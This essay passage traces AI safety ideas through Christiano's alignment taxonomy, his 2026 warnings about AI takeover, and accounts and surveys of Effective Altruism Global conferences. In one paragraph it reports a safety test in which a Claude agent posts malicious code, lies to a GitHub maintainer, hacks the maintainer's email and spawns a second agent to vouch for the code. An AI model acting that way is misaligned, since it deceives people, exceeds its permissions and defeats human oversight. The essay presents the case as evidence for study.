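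Those audiences now hear much stronger claims. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### Paul Christiano's map of the problem

Christiano's 2019 talk shows how different kinds of AI safety work fit together. He must have given it by 20 November 2019, when Shah (2019) discussed its main slide in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*. Some listings, including the one for Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*, date the talk to 3 April 2020, which is probably when the transcript came out.

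Christiano split the goal of making AI go well into three parts: making AI competent, aligning it, and coping with its effects on the world. He focused mostly on "intent alignment", which means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that deliberately books an expensive flight to earn a commission has an alignment problem, while one that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood the date has a competence problem.

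An AI that is trying to do what people want can still make mistakes, so this is a modest goal. Shah still thought it was the major technical problem, because an AI with the right motivation would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, and its other failings would then matter less. Critch instead emphasized interactions between AIs. In 2020 he and David Krueger argued that these could cause a catastrophe even if every AI were aligned with its own user. Shah thought governments, courts and other institutions were better suited than technical researchers to dealing with that risk.

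Christiano used the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up by insisting on an aligned system. If an aligned AI is slower or more expensive than an unaligned one, developers will be tempted to use the unaligned one. One response is to get them to accept the tax, for instance through regulation or agreements between competitors. The other is to reduce it through research, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the kinds developers already use. Taylor had made a similar point in 2016, when she said a safe system shouldn't need much more computing power than its competitors. The term has caught on, and the EA Forum's reference entry on the *Alignment tax* cites Christiano's talk.

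For systems that learn, he further divided alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system pursues that objective, including in new situations. For example, a program might be trained to solve mazes in which a red arrow always marks the exit. Reaching the exit is the right objective to reward, but the program may learn to head for red arrows instead, and nobody would notice until it was given a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

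Outer alignment is easier when a human teacher understands the task, because the AI can imitate the teacher, learn from their feedback, or work out what they are trying to achieve. It is harder when the AI has to do things no human can demonstrate or judge. Christiano's preferred approach was to build a better teacher. In "amplification", a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. Researchers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the stronger AI. Amplification relies on people being able to break hard questions down this way, which may not always be possible. In "debate", a related method, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, which works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie.

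These ideas have lasted. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment*, a guide to the field, took much of its inspiration from this talk and a similar one by Shah. The CHAI researcher's *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists amplification and debate as examples of work on scalable oversight.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He made the case that November in the second annual Hinton Lectures, which he gave over three nights in Toronto.

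He told the audience that the risk of AI taking over within three years was high, Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. A takeover, as he described it, would put AI systems with their own goals in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as an individual would be against the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, and he hoped governments would slow it down. He thought many people might die in a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable. Tallinn had wanted to emphasise this environmental danger.

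Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the board member's shorter-term estimate and his wish for AI laboratories to stop working on algorithms immediately. The two figures are compatible, since the board member also said that much of the risk lay more than a year away.

Part of Christiano's argument was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique he helped develop that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. In Field's account, he and Hinton regarded it as a temporary fix because it rewards a system for getting high scores rather than for helping. Christiano's example came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, hacked the maintainer's email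 and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

This incident resembles two problems Taylor described in 2016: the story writer that manipulates its judge and the sandwich robot that stops people from interfering. It is good evidence that such behaviour can happen in a real system, but one incident can't show how common the behaviour is or how likely a takeover is.

Shah, whose overview of the field closely resembled Christiano's, is less pessimistic about alignment. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the interviewer listed the usual reasons to expect misaligned AI, including that inaccurate feedback may accidentally teach models to deceive and that current models already lie and exploit flaws in their training. Shah agreed that none had persuaded him that misalignment was likely.

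## What attendees, surveys and critics reported

### Two accounts of the 2017 conference

Two bloggers attended the 2017 San Francisco conference and wrote very different accounts of it. Scott Alexander, a doctor, published *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017) on his blog Slate Star Codex. He heard analysts from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had directed $260 million to charities mostly fighting malaria and parasitic infections. He also heard Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute predict that cheap meat substitutes would put factory farms out of business, and afterwards went with a group to try an Impossible Burger. In a breakout room, career coaches from 80,000 Hours advised students all day.

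Between talks, Alexander met people with odder concerns. One group researched ways to reduce the suffering of wild animals, including more humane insecticides. Another wanted to raise everyone's baseline happiness by altering consciousness directly, and a few people were asking whether fundamental particles can suffer. Alexander didn't think the movement divided into sensible and strange factions, because the same person might give a talk on river blindness and later admit to worrying about synthetic biology.

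Alexander's account barely mentions AI. The closest it comes is its description of MacAskill's closing speech, which urged attendees to "keep EA weird" and used a picture of Eliezer Yudkowsky to illustrate the point. Alexander had defended work on AI risk in 2015 and gave some of his own donations to it, so he may have left the subject out because it no longer seemed unusual enough to write about.

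Christopher Eldred went for the AI talks. He counted three speakers from the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and also mentioned engineers from DeepMind and researchers from the "Machine Learning Research Institute", by which he must have meant MIRI. Jan Leike of DeepMind and Malo Bourgon of MIRI do appear on panels in the published talks. Many of the people Eldred met worked on existential risk. Their commitment, and the absence of alcohol at the opening reception, reminded him of a religious gathering.

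The following Tuesday, Eldred went to a panel on AI and government hosted by the US Chamber of Commerce. He thought highly of one panellist, the former White House technology adviser Tom Kalil, but found the others less qualified than the speakers at EA Global. The panel mixed superintelligence, automation and algorithmic bias without explaining how they were related. Speakers at EA Global had separated short-term from long-term problems, which he found much more useful for thinking about policy. But most of the EA Global attendees he spoke to were worried about human-level AI, which he thought was not close. He preferred to work on the effects of systems that already existed or soon would.

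Both accounts can be accurate because no one could see more than a fraction of the programme. Five of the 30 published talks from 2017 were about AI. Ignoring timetable clashes, someone who picked ten of the 30 at random would miss all five about 11% of the time. Someone who wanted to hear about AI could attend all five, making up half of their ten talks. The Berkeley conference had been even more spread out, with three stages, three workshop rooms and five discussion rooms. Labenz listed the number of simultaneous activities among the organisers' mistakes, because it left attendees with few experiences in common.

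### Accounts from other years

A graduate student wrote about attending EA Global in Berkeley in *Effective Altruism and Grad School* (2016). The post includes a photo of Max Tegmark speaking by video link on ten myths about AI safety, so he may well have had his own session besides the Sunday panel. The student enjoyed meeting AI researchers. Before the conference, the student had thought giving time was better than giving money, but came to see donations as a good way to help after meeting people with established careers and no time to volunteer.

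*Reflections following EAG London* (2023), by Jonny Spicer, briefly compares that conference with the 2022 one in San Francisco. In San Francisco, Spicer was a relative newcomer with a less prestigious employer and a vaguer idea of what to get out of the conference. In London a year later, everyone Spicer asked for a meeting accepted. An attendee's standing and preparation seem to have affected what they could get from one-to-one meetings, although one person's experience is slim evidence.

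First-hand accounts of the San Francisco conferences of 2018 and 2019 are hard to find, as are accounts by anyone who entered AI safety through a meeting at one of the five Bay Area conferences. The closest account is of the 2015 conference, where the journalist Dylan Matthews met Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Matthews (2026) recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* that neither was working on AI safety full-time yet. Shlegeris later founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But both were already part of the movement when Matthews met them, and he did not suggest that the conference turned them towards AI.

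### What the surveys measured

CEA surveyed the Berkeley attendees twice, and Labenz reported the results. After the closing talk, 255 people, about a quarter of attendees, filled in a five-minute form and rated their satisfaction at 6.1 out of 7. A week later, 92 people answered a second survey, a response rate of about 9% if CEA sent it to everyone who attended. Of these, 14% (about 13 people) said the conference had significantly changed their life plans, and 27% (about 25 people) said it had changed how much they meant to give to effective charities. Labenz did not say whether any of the new plans involved AI.

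She warned that respondents may have been the attendees the conference had influenced most. Her figures allow a rough check. About 5% of respondents said they had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income. CEA counted 23 new signatories, or 2.3% of attendees, so respondents were about twice as likely to have signed as attendees in general. If the answers about life plans were skewed to the same degree, the true share would be about 6%, or some 60 people. But only four or five respondents had signed, so this correction could be far off.

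Later figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) provide less information about careers. CEA counted new connections per attendee specifically for the 2019 San Francisco conference, but the count doesn't show what resulted from them. For the series as a whole, CEA compared the value of attending with that of people's best alternative use of their time, and reported that some estimates of the ratio were as high as 15 to 1.

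In late 2020 Open Philanthropy ran a survey about careers among people who were doing, or considering, work to improve the long-term future, including technical AI safety research. Staff and their advisers chose 242 people whose careers they expected to do unusual good, and 217 (about 90%) replied. According to Open Philanthropy, each received $200, or a donation of that amount, for completing a form that took most people around three hours.

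Respondents first named, unprompted, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. Each item gained one point for every person it had slightly helped, three for every person it had helped and ten for every person it had helped a lot. It lost points on the same scale for hindering people.

No item received more than 10% of the points. Open Philanthropy found that CEA was among the few that did well on several measures, and that most of its points came from EA Global and EAGx. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CEA on the unprompted question, but it still ranked third before weighting for the expected value of people's careers. The conferences may have mattered more than this suggests, because someone who met a mentor at EA Global might have named the mentor instead. Individuals received about 30%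 of the credit among the answers to that question that staff could categorise.

The published results don't separate EA Global from EAGx, or San Francisco from London. The dates help, since most of the reported influences were from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes three of the Bay Area conferences. Eli Rose cautioned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was mostly about success stories. It captured very little about people who had started towards this work and then left, or who might have started under other conditions.

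People's answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one item as a top influence unprompted, then ranked a different one above it after seeing the list. Rose suspected that when people are asked whether an organisation helped them, they sometimes say whether they like it instead.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to the whole movement, found that more engaged respondents were more likely to call EA Global a positive influence. The conference may have made them more engaged, but CEA also deliberately admitted engaged people, so one would expect this pattern even if the conference had no effect.

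None of the surveys had a comparison group, such as similar applicants whom CEA had narrowly turned down, so attendees had to guess what they would have done without the conference. Someone who joined MIRI after talking to its staff in Berkeley could truthfully credit the conference, but might have joined soon afterward anyway.

### AI and the other causes

The complaint that AI was crowding out other causes predates the Berkeley conference. Matthews, then at Vox, attended EA Global at Google's campus in Mountain View in the summer of 2015 and wrote an article about it. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reproduces the opening. He knew effective altruists mainly as people who gave to global health charities and campaigned for farm animals, and was surprised by how much of the talk was about AI. He thought a movement dominated by white men from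 the technology industry was choosing problems that suited its members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes him calling the movement "increasingly obsessed with ideas and data that reflect the class position" of its members.

He also objected to the arithmetic behind the case for reducing existential risk. Bostrom had calculated that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving a billion lives today. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes Matthews's reply that such calculations give "a false sense of statistical precision". If nobody can tell whether a donation lowers the risk by one part in a quadrillion or not at all, multiplying by a huge number of future people doesn't help. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but many people in AI safety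 think the risk is large, and a risk as high as Christiano's coin flip would be alarming even without counting future generations.

CEA staff answered that effective altruism was still a broad movement in which people focused on AI were a minority. They noted that the featured speaker just before the AI panel was Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy. They agreed that it was indefensible to call global poverty a "rounding error", as Matthews had heard attendees do, and accepted some of his criticism about diversity and self-congratulation. The programme also included a talk by Jeff Kaufman, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), which argued for work on poverty. He had expected to be on a panel, and skipped lunch to write the talk in two hours.

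Alexander, who had not attended, checked the programme and reported in Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* that one of about thirty events was explicitly about AI and two more were about existential risk in general. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI. He suggested that AI looked dominant because people were used to seeing it ignored everywhere else. As in 2017, both accounts could be right, because Alexander was counting sessions, while Matthews was also going by his conversations, most of which were about AI risk.

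The session lists from later Bay Area conferences mostly support CEA against the criticism that organisers were letting AI take over. From 2016 to 2018, AI's share of the known sessions peaked at about a sixth in 2017, and in 2018 it was well below the share for animals.

But Matthews was also describing a trend in the movement, and the evidence supports him on that. Rethink Priorities found that support for work on global poverty had fallen steadily since 2015 while support for work on AI risk had risen, although this could reflect who was joining and leaving rather than people changing their minds. Support for animal welfare also rose, so AI did not displace every other cause. At EA Global in San Francisco in 2018, the interviewer Rob Wiblin told the audience that there had been "a distinct movement" towards existential risk since 2012, without many new arguments to explain it.

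Matthews now says he was wrong to think that AI was a bad bet. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would already be responding, but he came to think they were worse at prediction than he had believed. He concluded that the people he met in 2015 had been right to take the possibility seriously, though not that they had all judged the risk correctly, since they disagreed with one another.

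Being right about AI's progress doesn't show that the money and careers devoted to AI safety did any good. On the EA Forum's copy of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter doubted that AI safety organisations had achieved much that companies wouldn't have done anyway to make their products reliable. Other commenters credited the movement with helping to staff government safety institutes and independent evaluators. Another noted that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth roughly $37.8 billion by that commenter's estimate. If even a modest part of that goes to global health and animal welfare, the turn towards AI could bring those causes more money than it cost them, but most of the money is still only pledged, and the amount depends on Anthropic's value.

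### The rules for journalists

The 2015 conference was on the record, but Matthews says CEA changed the rule for reporters at every later event because of his article.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) told attendees in its guide for the 2022 conference that a few journalists would be there. Informal conversations and talks were off the record by default, but journalists could ask for interviews and quote from those. CEA advised attendees to avoid interviews they hadn't prepared for, and to speak for themselves rather than for effective altruism as a whole. They could decline interviews and, if they misspoke, ask the reporter to use a corrected version.

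This policy is reasonable for an event where people discuss job applications and half-formed ideas with strangers. It also means that a reporter who had one conversation after another about AI in 2022, as Matthews did in 2015, could not have quoted from any of those conversations without asking for an interview.

### Closeness to the AI laboratories

Other critics are more concerned about the movement's contribution to AI companies than about what other causes lost to AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2024 that seven interlocking ideologies lie behind the race to build AGI, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains. These include effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to the far future. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between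 the two, Bostrom is an example of how the ideologies overlap, because he helped found longtermism and his institute shared offices with CEA for years. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the links between eugenics and the push for AGI as a whole.

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published less than three months after the San Francisco conference, reported the related complaint that effective altruists avoid structural problems in favour of "abstract math". It noted that critics say much the same about the technology industry.

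Nobody disputes that these people were close, since they shared offices and conference panels. The more serious charge is that their closeness sped up the AI race. One commenter on Matthews's essay thought it plausible that early AI safety advocates had done so by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another, helping OpenAI get started and getting future laboratory leaders obsessed with the technology. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, also suggested that the early warnings may have made things worse. EA Global is open to the same charge on a smaller scale, because it let laboratory researchers speak to capable people who were looking for a career.

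The case for contact with the AI laboratories starts with the skills that safety research requires. 80,000 Hours discussed several kinds of safety research in an interview with two safety-minded engineers from OpenAI and Google Brain. MIRI's work on decision theory can be done with little more than a whiteboard, but teaching a system from human feedback, or checking that it has learned what its designers wanted, requires people who can build and train such systems. Many of those people worked at the laboratories, and anyone hoping to change how a laboratory trained its models had to talk to them or join them.

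Human feedback is also an awkward example for defenders of contact with the laboratories, because the technique Christiano helped develop for safety reasons made language models much more useful as products. The worry that the conferences sped up AI development is most plausible for 2016 and 2017, when OpenAI was small and a few good recruits could have noticeably sped up its work. By 2022 the leading laboratories could hire from almost anywhere, so a weekend conference at the Palace of Fine Arts is unlikely to have sped them up much.
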